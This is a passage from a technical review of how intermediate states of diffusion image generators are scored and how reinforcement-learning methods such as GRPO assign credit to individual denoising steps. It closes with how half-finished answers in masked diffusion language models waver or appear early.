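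Losing the best seed also lowers the final score only slightly, because another good one usually remains. Except with the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best seed left after each cut scored on average about 0.01 lower on ImageReward than the best seed before it. For comparison, the whole method raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.431 to 1.224.

Guimarães and Perona also checked the images with GenEval and a human rating, neither of which was used in the selection. For the human rating, three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided.

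| Generator | Method | GenEval | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | 43.4% | 43.1% |
| | Best of 4 | 54.2% | 59.4% |
| | Seed pruning | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| SDXL | One image | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| | Best of 4 | 62.9% | 68.2% |
| | Seed pruning | 64.5% | 71.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | One image | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| | Best of 4 | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| | Seed pruning | 74.7% | 84.1% |

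As with FK steering, most of the improvement came from making several images and choosing the best. Seed pruning added one to three points in the human ratings. Each human percentage is based on 553 images, with a standard error of about two points, so none of these differences is convincing alone, but all three are positive. Pruning also added little time. SDXL took 13.7 seconds with pruning, compared with 12.5 for best-of-4 and 23.9 for best-of-8, which starts from as many seeds as pruning does.

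Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains when the goal, such as aesthetic quality, depends on fine detail, because the generator adds that detail after the cuts. This fits their finding that, at most stages, early ImageReward scores predict final ones better than early HPS scores do.

### Probes inside the generator

A generator's internal activations may contain information that the blurry predicted image doesn't show. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train small networks, called probes, to predict the final score from these activations. They generated 500,000 images per generator, using five seeds for each of 100,000 captions, and trained a separate probe for each reward model. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and actual final scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

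| Steps done | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Guo, Wei and Jing report a correlation of 0.99 after a fifth of the steps, but they seem to have calculated it across prompts, so it may not be as much better than the early rankings of Yu and colleagues as it looks. They don't say that they calculated it within prompts, and their training loss compares all images in a batch, including those for different prompts. Their probe for ImageReward also receives the prompt's text, so it could learn which prompts usually lead to high scores.

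An experiment on FLUX.1-dev supports this reading. Removing the part of the training loss that aligns the probe's image features with the prompt lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.66. All images of one prompt share the same text, so the text alone can't rank them. But it can help the probe recognize how well an image matches the prompt, so the drop doesn't prove that the probe mostly ranks prompts.

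Guo, Wei and Jing also compared their probes with simply scoring the predicted clean image. After 20% of the steps, scores from BLIP-ITM, a standard evaluator, had a Spearman correlation of about 0.52 with its final scores, compared with 0.98 for the probe. They again don't say whether this figure is within-prompt or pooled. The gap is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that models that score finished images need retraining before they can score early ones.

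Choosing among seeds tests ranking within a single prompt, and here the probes did help. Guo, Wei and Jing ran five seeds for 20% of the steps and finished only the one with the highest predicted score, which takes 36% of the computation needed to finish all five. On FLUX.1-dev, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.92 to 1.79. The 0.92 is the average of all five finished images, so the comparison shows that the probe beats random choice, but it doesn't show how close the probe comes to picking the best of the five.

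The size of the gain is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. In a second experiment on FLUX.1-dev, the average was about 0.95 without selection, about 1.36 when choosing one image from 10, and about 1.45 when choosing one from 100. Choosing from five, as in the first experiment, should not do better than choosing from 100. The second experiment is probably more realistic, and it still shows a clear benefit from early selection.

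Other researchers use attention, the mechanism by which the generator relates image regions to words. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) reports that early attention to the most important words strongly predicts how well the finished image will match the prompt, and uses this signal to stop generation from poor seeds. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) trains a small network on early attention features and tests it by choosing among 10 seeds for one prompt and among four rewritten prompts. Only the choice among seeds is a within-prompt test, because choosing among rewritten prompts rewards a predictor for recognizing which wording tends to work, a different skill that is still useful in practice.

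### A verifier for every step or only for the last

In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly compared judging the finished image with judging every step, using the masked generator Show-o. They call Show-o autoregressive, although it fills in masked image tokens in parallel over 18 rounds. Their verifier was LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input. They asked it whether an image matched its prompt and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

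The outcome verifier scored 20 finished images and picked the best. The step verifier scored the candidates after every round and kept the best one, and Show-o continued from it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested each verifier without further training and after fine-tuning it on about 300,000 labeled images.

An unfinished image is labeled "yes" for the step verifier if any of four completions by Show-o is good. This is the "hard" label of *Math-Shepherd*, and it hides large differences in the chance of success. A state with a 30% chance of success per completion gets a "yes" 76% of the time, and one with a 60% chance gets it 97% of the time.

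The third verifier in the comparison, the Potential Assessment Reward Model (PARM), first checks whether each of the 20 unfinished images is clear enough to judge. If an image isn't, generation continues without a score for that round. Once it is, PARM judges whether the image could still become a good match for the prompt, and generation of that image stops if the answer is "no". PARM then picks the best of the images that reach the end. If it has rejected all 20, it picks the one with the lowest probability of "no".

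These are the GenEval results:

| Verifier | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% | 49% | 28% |
| Outcome, untrained | 61% | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| Outcome, fine-tuned | 63% | 72% | 65% | 33% |
| Every step, untrained | 53% | 51% | 54% | 23% |
| Every step, fine-tuned | 55% | 55% | 54% | 29% |
| PARM | 67% | 77% | 68% | 45% |

The outcome verifier raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, but the step verifier raised it by at most 2. According to Guo, Zhang and colleagues, the step verifier helped less because early images are too blurry to judge, since Show-o has filled in only some of the regions, and late images look too similar to tell apart.

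Committing to one candidate after every round probably also hurt the step verifier's results. An early mistake eliminated all the alternatives, and later candidates looked alike partly because they shared earlier tokens. The outcome verifier, by contrast, compared 20 independent images. The experiment therefore shows that this form of step-by-step selection fails, but the intermediate images may still contain useful information.

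PARM avoids both problems by keeping the images separate and waiting until they are clear. Show-o typically produces its first clear image between rounds 8 and 12 of 18. For training, Guo, Zhang and colleagues labeled images from before round 10 as unclear and those from after round 11 as clear. They labeled each image's potential by whether its own finished version was good.

PARM evaluates samples much later than seed pruning, which first discards seeds after a quarter of the steps. Its four-point lead over the fine-tuned outcome verifier could come from these mid-process evaluations, but PARM was also trained on more examples (400,000 in total) and on three related tasks together. The overall scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

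### Discarding candidates and training on scores

Many errors in an early ranking are harmless when the ranking is used only to discard candidates. If a method keeps four of eight images, it doesn't matter whether the early score mixes up the first with the second or the seventh with the eighth, and the final choice uses the finished images. The early score only needs to keep one good candidate in the upper half, and a mistake affects just one request. In the experiments of Guimarães and Perona, losing the best seed did little harm. However, the method can't recover an image it wrongly drops, so cutting the pool to one image very early requires a more accurate score.

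GRPO learns from every image in a group, so errors in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking matter too. Among images for the same prompt, the original reward models' scores after seven of 35 steps have an estimated correlation of 0.39 with the final scores, so they explain only about 15% of the variation in final scores.

Random errors in early scores slow training but cancel out over many groups, while systematic errors persist. If early scores favor cartoonish images in every group, each update pushes the generator toward such images. When the scores are used only to prune candidates, the generator doesn't change, and the final score can still correct some of the bias. This may be one reason why Deng and colleagues got worse results when they trained with one-step scores than with the final reward alone, even though similar scores work well for pruning.

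Rewarding individual steps requires even more accurate scores than pruning does. Savani and colleagues reward the change in score from one state to the next, so the errors in both scores affect the reward. If each score has an independent error of 0.3, the difference has an error of about 0.42, even though the true gain from a single step may be small. Scores that rank samples well enough for pruning can therefore still give a poor estimate of which step helped.

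In *Know Your Step*, Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026) train with early scores and also report how well those scores agree with final ones. Their method, TAFS-GRPO, starts from pure noise, predicts a clean image in one step, adds fresh noise at a lower level and predicts again, four times in total. A reward model scores the second, third and fourth predictions. Across 1,000 training prompts, the Pearson correlations with the score of the fourth prediction were:

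| Early score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Second prediction | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Third prediction | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Yue and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that the early scores are valid training signals. But the correlations are pooled across prompts, so differences between prompts may account for much of them. Training removes those differences because it compares each image only with others for the same prompt and at the same stage. By the formula given earlier, if differences between prompts made up 68% of the variance in both scores and the prompt averages matched perfectly, the pooled correlation would be 0.68 even with no agreement within prompts.

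The training results are better evidence than the correlations. Yue and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with PickScore and CLIP as rewards and varied how many predictions received their own score. They used HPSv2.1 only for evaluation and tested all models with eight steps:

| Training | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.68 | 25.95 | 0.280 |
| TAFS-GRPO, last prediction only | 21.77 | 24.60 | 0.288 |
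| TAFS-GRPO, two predictions | 22.02 | 26.17 | 0.301 |
| TAFS-GRPO, all three | 22.46 | 27.68 | 0.353 |
| Flow-GRPO, final reward only | 22.26 | 27.72 | 0.304 |

Within TAFS-GRPO, scoring more predictions clearly helped. However, the version trained only on the final reward was a weak baseline, since its CLIP score fell below the untrained model's even though CLIP was one of its rewards. Flow-GRPO, which also uses only the final reward but samples differently, matched full TAFS-GRPO on CLIP and came close on PickScore.

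The early scores in TAFS-GRPO may also help even if they don't predict the final result. TAFS-GRPO trains a generator to need only a few steps, so improving each one-step prediction is partly a goal in itself. Within-prompt accuracy matters more when early scores have to predict the result of a long sampling run, as in Flow-GRPO's ten-step runs.

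## Turning scores into credit for single denoising steps

After scoring the intermediate states of a sampling run, a training method must turn those scores into credit for each step. It could reward a step with the level, which is the score of the state the step produces. Most recent methods instead reward the gain, which is the score after the step minus the score before it.

Suppose two three-step runs start from the same noise, which scores 0.3. Run A then scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and run B scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, so B ends with the better image. The levels, meaning the scores after each step, add up to 1.9 for A and 1.7 for B, so a method that maximizes their sum would rank A higher because of its early scores. The gains, meaning the changes in score at each step, add up to 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so maximizing their sum would rank B higher. The process-supervised version of GRPO in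 *DeepSeekMath* adds up normalized levels, so it can rank runs wrongly in the same way.

The sum of gains telescopes, which means that all the scores in the middle cancel. If S(x_t) is the score of the state at noise level t, three equal steps give

[S(x_{2/3}) − S(x₁)] + [S(x_{1/3}) − S(x_{2/3})] + [S(x₀) − S(x_{1/3})] = S(x₀) − S(x₁)

S(x₀) is the reward of the finished image. The total depends only on the finished image and the starting noise, however inaccurate the intermediate scores are.

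### Gains as shaping and as advantages

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general result of this kind, that potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds to each step's reward the potential after the step minus the potential before it. When the added rewards are summed, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving an amount the policy can't influence. Rewarding gains is a special case. If an unfinished sample's potential is its score and a finished sample's potential is zero, the usual final reward plus the shaping terms gives each step a reward equal to its gain in score.

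The theorem assumes that the learner credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. Two methods from 2026, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO, credit a step only with its own gain. This is correct if the scores are true values for the sampler in use, because the gain then equals the step's advantage.

If a method copies the final reward to every step, each step is credited with the other steps' gains as well as its own, because the final reward equals the starting value plus all the gains in true value. The other steps' gains average to zero whatever this step did, so this uniform credit is right on average but noisy. If ten steps contribute equally to the variance of the final reward, uniform credit has ten times the variance of a single gain. Better credit should therefore mainly make learning faster and steadier.

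For runs A and B, four ways of assigning credit give these amounts before normalization:

| Credit for each step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Level after the step | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Gain | +0.4, 0, −0.2 | 0, +0.2, +0.4 |
| Final reward minus the score before the step | +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | +0.6, +0.6, +0.4 |

The last row adds a step's own gain to all the later ones, as the shaping theorem requires.

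### Errors, starting noise and normalization

Suppose run A's two scores of 0.7 are too high and both states have a true value of 0.4. The first step then gets a gain of +0.4 instead of +0.1, and the last step gets −0.2 instead of +0.1. The total is still 0.2, but training reinforces the first step too strongly and penalizes the last step even though it helped. Credit based on the final reward is safer because it gives the first step +0.2 whatever the middle scores are. An error in the score before a step also can't favor one action over another, because all actions from that state share it.

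Starting noise matters when a method compares score gains across runs. A run that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 gains 0.5, while one that rises from 0.7 to 0.9 gains only 0.2, although its final image is better. This can be fair, because the steps should get no credit for lucky starting noise. But if 0.1 was an underestimate, the first step gets credit for correcting the score. When all runs start from the same noise, they share this error, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

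Normalizing each step's gains separately can undo the telescoping. If one run has gains of +0.20 and −0.01 and another has −0.20 and +0.01, the first-step gains are divided by 0.20 and the second-step gains by 0.01. The first run then gets +1 and −1, and the second gets −1 and +1. Both add up to zero, although the first run produced a far better image. The signs are still correct, but tiny late gains, which may be mostly scoring error, count as much as large early ones.

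Dividing all gains by one common standard deviation keeps their relative sizes (+1.41 and −0.07 for the first run). However, subtracting one common mean compares early gains with late ones, so if early steps usually raise the score, even a poor early step can get a positive advantage. This offset is the same for every possible action at a step, so it cancels out over many samples, but it makes individual updates noisier.

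### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

Savani and colleagues normalize jointly and share the starting noise. One iteration of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and one starting noise, and run the ten-step SDE sampler several times from that noise.
2. From every state, take five ODE steps to a clean image and score it with the reward model.
3. Subtract each score from the next one to get the gains.
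4. Subtract the mean of all gains in the group, across runs and steps, and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Update the generator as in Flow-GRPO, but with each step's normalized gain in place of the image's advantage.

Normalizing separately at each step slowed training but led to a similar final reward. Crediting each step with later gains as well as its own, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, brought no significant improvement.

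The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in four combinations of prompts and reward models. The method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all of them and reached a visibly higher reward in three. It needed a half to a third as many iterations to reach a given reward, and 20–40% less time. Savani and colleagues also tested models trained with PickScore on GenEval, which wasn't a training reward:

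| Guidance | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | Stepwise-Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 28% | 60% | 60% |
| 4.5 | 63% | 68% | 71% |

At guidance 4.5, the largest differences were in counting (70% against 64%) and position (29% against 24%). The two methods tied without guidance, which fits the expectation that better credit affects how fast a model learns more than how well it finally performs. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO was also more stable. When the reward was 80% text accuracy and 20% PickScore, it kept improving, while Flow-GRPO diverged after about 500 training steps.

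One comparison in the paper is misleading. Savani and colleagues compare the method's score of 87%, reached after 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval itself, with 72% for Flow-GRPO. But Flow-GRPO's own paper reports 95%, so the result doesn't show that stepwise credit leads to a higher maximum score.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for rewarding immediate gains. Branislav Kveton and others had earlier found that taking the largest gain at every step is nearly optimal if the reward never falls and the gains diminish. Savani and colleagues don't verify these conditions, and their own example curves violate the first, since the scores dip and recover.

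### DenseGRPO

Deng and colleagues score each state by finishing it with all the remaining ODE steps, and they normalize the gains separately at each step. The rest of the setup follows Flow-GRPO, with groups of 24 images. They also compare DenseGRPO with their own adaptation of CoCA, a 2025 method that divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar the latents are. Each row shows a separate training task, tested on the measure that served as its reward:

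| Reward | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | With CoCA | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Text accuracy | 59% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.63 | 24.64 |

The first two tasks left little room for improvement. The clearest result is on PickScore, where DenseGRPO improved on the untrained model by 2.92 and Flow-GRPO by 1.59. DenseGRPO's results were more mixed on measures not used in training.

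In an ablation, Deng and colleagues rewarded each step with the level of the next state instead of the gain, and this also beat Flow-GRPO. The example of runs A and B doesn't apply here, because the ablation doesn't add up levels over a run. It compares each level only with the levels of other images at the same step. Subtracting the score before the step doesn't change the average update, because that score doesn't depend on the action. The subtraction only removes differences that the images had before the step, so gains should give a less noisy signal than levels.

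DenseGRPO also changes how much noise the sampler adds. At Flow-GRPO's setting of a = 0.7, nearly all runs lost score at a late step, around t = 0.2. With a = 0.5, gains and losses at that step were better balanced, but the sampler explored less. Deng and colleagues therefore set the noise separately for each step before training. They sample a batch of runs and count the gains and losses at each step. If the two counts are nearly equal, they raise the noise slightly, and otherwise they lower it. After many rounds, each step has about as much noise as it can take before losses outnumber gains.

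Deng and colleagues argue that a step with only losses gives training no positive guidance. But their normalization subtracts the group's mean, which gives the least harmful actions a positive advantage and weakens this argument. A more plausible problem is that with too much noise, the sampler compares mostly damaged images.

### Weights from noise levels and similarity

A method can also keep the final reward and only change how much of it each step gets. Shentao Yang, Tianqi Chen and Mingyuan Zhou did this for preference optimization in 2024, before GRPO was applied to image generators. They assumed that every step has its own unobserved reward and added a discount that emphasizes early steps. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the last of ten steps would count 39% as much as the first. The discount doesn't depend on what happened in a particular run.

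According to Savani and colleagues, the 2025 method TempFlow-GRPO instead weights each step's advantage by σ_t·√h, the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at that step. At a = 0.7 and a step size of 0.1, the weight is 0.66 at t = 0.9 and 0.07 at t = 0.1, so the early step gets nine times the weight of the late one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, calculate the weights separately for each run. They compute the cosine similarity between each latent and the final latent, and weight each step by how much it raises this similarity. Steps that lower it get almost no weight. The weights add up to one, and each one multiplies the advantage of the finished image.

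However, similarity to the final latent rises during sampling whatever the picture shows. If the image and the noise are unrelated and equally large, the similarity at noise level t on the straight path between them is (1 − t)/√((1 − t)² + t²). With ten equal steps, the step from t = 0.7 to 0.6 then gets the largest weight, 16%, while the first step gets 11% and the last less than 1%. Much of the weighting therefore probably reflects the noise level. The weights also can't be negative, so a harmful step in a good run isn't penalized.

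The second part of Li and colleagues' method handles several rewards at once. For each image, it selects the mixture of the rewards' advantages that is closest to zero. If an image has an advantage of +1 for matching the prompt and −1 for aesthetics, the two cancel and the image contributes nothing. If the advantages are +1 and +0.2, the rule selects +0.2. An extra term relaxes the rule for images whose advantages add up to a positive number. In the paper's formulas, the mixture varies only between images and stays the same throughout a run, although Li and colleagues describe it as adapting to each timestep.

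They trained FLUX.1-dev with the first three measures in this table as rewards:

| Training | CLIP | Aesthetic score | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | 6.25 | 0.299 | 1.10 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.262 | 6.89 | 0.302 | 1.02 |
| Reward mixing only | 0.279 | 6.21 | 0.305 | 1.13 |
| Step weights only | 0.271 | 6.33 | 0.310 | 1.26 |
| Both | 0.307 | 6.60 | 0.323 | 1.20 |

Step weights alone did better than DanceGRPO's uniform credit on every metric except aesthetics, and they gave the best result on ImageReward, which wasn't a training reward. The comparison doesn't include a version that uses the same fixed weights for every run, so it doesn't show whether measuring similarity on each run is worthwhile.

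### Branching and turning points

TempFlow-GRPO can also isolate the effect of one step by branching. The sampler follows the ODE to some state, takes one random SDE step several times from there, and finishes every branch with the ODE. Only that step is random, so it alone causes the differences between the final rewards. All branches have the same score before the step, so final rewards and gains rank them identically. An objection by Savani and colleagues therefore does not hold for branches from a common state. They argue that TempFlow-GRPO still relies on the final reward and so measures correlation with the outcome, whereas gains measure what a step caused.

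The other objection is that branching at every step takes compute that grows with the square of the number of steps. But with ten steps, it takes about 45 ODE steps per image in the group, compared with 50 for the look-aheads of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. Granular-GRPO, another 2025 method, also branches but trains only the first eight of 16 steps.

A step can matter more than its immediate gain suggests if later steps build on it. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* proposes TurningPoint-GRPO to account for this. Like DenseGRPO, the method scores states with full ODE look-aheads and normalizes each step separately. A turning point is a step where the score switches direction to match its overall change from the starting noise to the finished image. Turning points receive the final reward minus the score before the step, while most other steps receive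 their immediate gain.

Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The second step turns a fall into a rise, so its credit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 instead of 0.1. This makes sense if the second step made the later rise possible. But if the scores are true values, the 0.3 after the second step already includes everything that step made likely, and the rise to 0.9 is due to the third step. Which steps get the larger credit also depends on how the run ended, so the rule tends to exaggerate their contribution.

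The paper reports reruns of the competing methods in the same setup. With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO reached 24.02, TempFlow-GRPO with branching alone reached 24.45, and TurningPoint-GRPO reached 24.73. On GenEval, all three scored between 96.7% and 97.3%. The main results don't include a version that uses plain gains at every step, so they don't separate the benefit of turning points from that of gains.

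### A learned critic

A learned critic, a model that estimates the value of each state, can replace look-aheads. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, turn a copy of the generator into a critic and train it to predict the final rewards of the generator's own runs directly from noisy latents.

The generator learns with PPO, an older algorithm that, like GRPO, limits the size of each update. PPO can credit a step with its own gain, the sum of the gains from that step onward, or a blend of the two. Liang and colleagues use the sum, so a step's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the step. A bad prediction therefore makes the credit noisier but doesn't systematically favor the wrong action. But an early step's credit also includes the randomness of every later step. If all ten steps contribute equally to the variance,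 the first step's credit is as noisy as uniform credit, and only the last step's credit is as precise as a single gain.

The next table compares the critic with GRPO and with DDPO, which uses the final reward without a critic or groups. All methods generated the same number of images per iteration and trained for 300 iterations without guidance. Each figure comes from a model trained only on the reward being reported.

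| Generator and reward | DDPO | GRPO | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GenEval | 54.6% | 58.9% | 63.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.275 | 0.378 | 0.391 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | diverged | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | 0.225 | 0.360 | 0.364 |

The critic beat GRPO in every comparison, but only slightly on the stronger generator. GRPO needs a group of images for each prompt, whereas the critic needs only one, so it trains on more prompts with the same number of images. Part of its lead may come from this variety rather than from better credit assignment.

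The results also depended on how the critic was trained and designed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training the critic alone for 15 iterations before updating the generator raised GenEval accuracy from 54.2% to 63.9%, but 100 iterations gave only 59.3%. On the newer generator, feeding the noise level directly into the critic's output layers raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.350 to 0.364. Critics built from CLIP, BLIP or HPSv2.1, which read decoded images, led to lower rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and took about three times as long to compute values.

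### Whether early steps matter most

Savani and colleagues find that gains and losses in score are largest at the first steps and shrink toward the end. They conclude that early decisions about composition drive most of the improvement. But a large gain isn't direct evidence that a decision was important. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds far more noise to early steps, so scores would vary more there in any case, and errors in early look-aheads add to the variation.

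A better test is to leave steps out of training. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* does this for TurningPoint-GRPO by making only some of the ten steps random. The model trained faster and did slightly better with eight random steps than with all ten, but its performance fell sharply with four. The last one or two steps seem to matter little, though training only the first few isn't enough.

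The other argument for stepwise credit is that uniform credit reinforces early mistakes that later steps repair. In an example from Savani and colleagues, one run's score dips at t = 0.86 and another's at t = 0.71, yet both scores end near 0.90.

The objection holds for a single run but not on average. Suppose a mistake lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.3 and a lucky repair then raises the final reward to 0.8. With 0.5 as the baseline, uniform credit gives both steps +0.3, whereas crediting each step with its change in value gives −0.2 and +0.5. But the average reward across all runs with this mistake is 0.3, so uniform credit also gives the mistake −0.2 on average. Using the changes in value gives the right answer with fewer samples.

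A flaw that later steps always repair doesn't lower the state's value, but it might still appear in a short look-ahead, which would then penalize a harmless step. Some dips in the curves may therefore come from the five-step look-ahead rather than real mistakes.

### Better credit or better noise

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO both also change the sampler, which could account for part of their success. Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves too much noise in the latent when it takes few steps. After a step from t = 0.2 to 0.1 with a = 0.7, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13, while the network was trained on 0.10 at that timestep. This probably helps explain why Deng and colleagues saw the score fall in nearly every run around t = 0.2.

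The alternative sampler of Savani and colleagues sets the amounts of old and new noise so that their variances add up correctly:

x_{t−h} = (1 − t + h)·x̂₀ + √((t − h)² − σ²)·ε̂ + σ·z, with σ = 0.9·(t − h)·√(1 − t)

The new sampler substantially improved both Flow-GRPO and the stepwise method. The stepwise method still learned faster when both used it, so stepwise credit helps independently of the sampler. The main comparisons used Flow-GRPO's original sampler for both methods, so the new sampler doesn't explain those results either. The new sampler adds much less randomness early on (a standard deviation of 0.23 at t = 0.9, compared with 0.66 in Flow-GRPO), so Flow-GRPO's very large early noise is evidently unnecessary for training.

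In a similar check by Deng and colleagues, DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO with uniform noise at a = 0.7, and calibrated noise improved it further. The 1.33 gap in PickScore between DenseGRPO and Flow-GRPO therefore reflects both the dense rewards and the calibrated noise.

Differences between implementations can be as large as the improvement from a new method. Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 23.31 in Deng and colleagues' table and 24.02 in the rerun for TurningPoint-GRPO, although both followed the same basic setup. This difference of 0.71 equals TurningPoint-GRPO's whole improvement over Flow-GRPO in that rerun. Only comparisons within one paper are therefore much use for judging how well a method assigns credit.

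Training can also improve without any new information about which step helped. *Pave-GRPO* (Ling, Bu et al., 2026) splits each recorded sampling step into two or three smaller ones during the update. It then computes the probability of reaching the recorded next state through ODE steps followed by a final SDE step. This lets the same final reward train the network at noise levels that the original run skipped. On FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv3 and CLIP as rewards, the method raised HPSv3 to 14.62, from 14.25 with Flow-GRPO, and increased the time per training step from 71 to 77 seconds. Doubling the number of sampling steps instead gave 14.37 and took 136 seconds per training step.

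Ling and colleagues write that their code builds on a variant of Flow-GRPO with stepwise rewards, but their published objective assigns the same advantage to every step of an image. If the code matches the objective, the improvement came from training at more noise levels, not from better credit for individual steps.

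## What half-finished text reveals about how an answer is reached

A reward model reduces an intermediate state to a number, but a person can also read half-masked text. If a masked language model is writing out the solution to a math problem, anyone can stop it midway and see which parts of the reasoning are filled in and the current answer. But the text alone doesn't show which words influenced which others, so a reader can't tell from it whether they are watching the model reason.

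To get an intermediate answer, a researcher stops at some step, fills every remaining mask with its most probable token, and reads the answer from the result. This is the text counterpart of the predicted clean sample, and it needs no extra network pass. The filled-in tokens are only predictions and can change until the sampler commits them. A standard sampler keeps committed tokens for good.

### Correct answers that disappear

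In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) read off the intermediate answer at every step and found that correct answers often appear midway and then disappear, which they call temporal oscillation. In one math problem, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but ended with 2 at step 64. The table compares how often LLaDA-8B-Instruct was right at the final step with how often it was right at at least one step. SVAMP contains simple word problems, and Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target number.

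| Dataset | Answer length (tokens) | Finally correct | Ever correct | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| | 512 | 78.2% | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| MATH500 | 128 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 28.4% |
| | 512 | 35.8% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| SVAMP | 128 | 84.0% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| | 512 | 84.7% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| | 512 | 16.4% | 21.1% | 16.4% |

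If the model wavers between two guesses, the problem counts as "ever correct" when either guess is right, and only someone who already knows the solution can pick out the step with the right guess. So the gap doesn't mean that the model worked out these answers and then lost them.

Voting over steps, which needs no such knowledge, gives each intermediate answer a weight of exp(5(1 − t)) and selects the answer with the largest total. The last step therefore counts about 148 times as much as the first and 12 times as much as the middle one. Over the four datasets and three answer lengths, voting raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average, about a fifth of the average gap. Equal weights lowered accuracy in eight of the twelve cases, so early answers are mostly worse than late ones.

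Wang and colleagues measure how much the answer wavers during generation by grouping the intermediate answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups' shares. If 48 of 64 steps give the answer 25 and the other 16 give 2, the entropy is 0.56. If all steps agree, it is 0. Runs that end with a correct answer have lower entropy on average, so an overseer who doesn't know the solution could treat high entropy as a warning sign.

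### Answers that appear early

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, looked at problems that LLaDA-8B eventually solved and measured when the correct answer first became the top prediction. On GSM8K, this had happened for the following shares of problems:

| How the sampler fills masks | After 25% of steps | After 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
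| Most confident tokens first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The 97% highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from filling in tokens in random order, which is a poor way to generate text. In a separate comparison, the model solved 63.8% of GSM8K problems with random order and 71.3% when it filled in confident tokens first. The runs also differed in block size, since the confidence-based runs worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens and the random runs treated all 256 positions as one block.

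All these figures are based on when the correct answer first appears, but an answer that appears early can still disappear and return. They also exclude problems where the model settled early on a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues use early answers to save computation. Their method, Prophet, tracks the gap between the two highest logits (the network's raw scores for tokens), averaged over the positions reserved for the answer. When the average gap reaches 7.5 in the first third of the run, 5 in the second or 2.5 in the last, Prophet fills all remaining masks at once. A gap of 7.5 makes the top token about 1,800 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 2.5 makes it about 12 times as probable.

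The largest speed-up was 3.4 times, for Dream-7B on Sudoku, with accuracy unchanged at 89.0%. On GSM8K the speed-up was 1.6 to 1.7 times, and accuracy stayed within a point of the full run. Across twelve benchmarks and two models, the largest loss in accuracy was 3.3 points.

Prophet shows that the last steps are often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the model reaches its answers without written reasoning. On GSM8K, it stopped LLaDA after about 160 of 256 steps on average, when more than half of the text was already in place.

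### Whether the explanation produced the answer

If a model's answer was final before the model wrote its explanation, the explanation didn't produce the answer and may only be a rationalization. But a correct early prediction doesn't show that the answer was already final.

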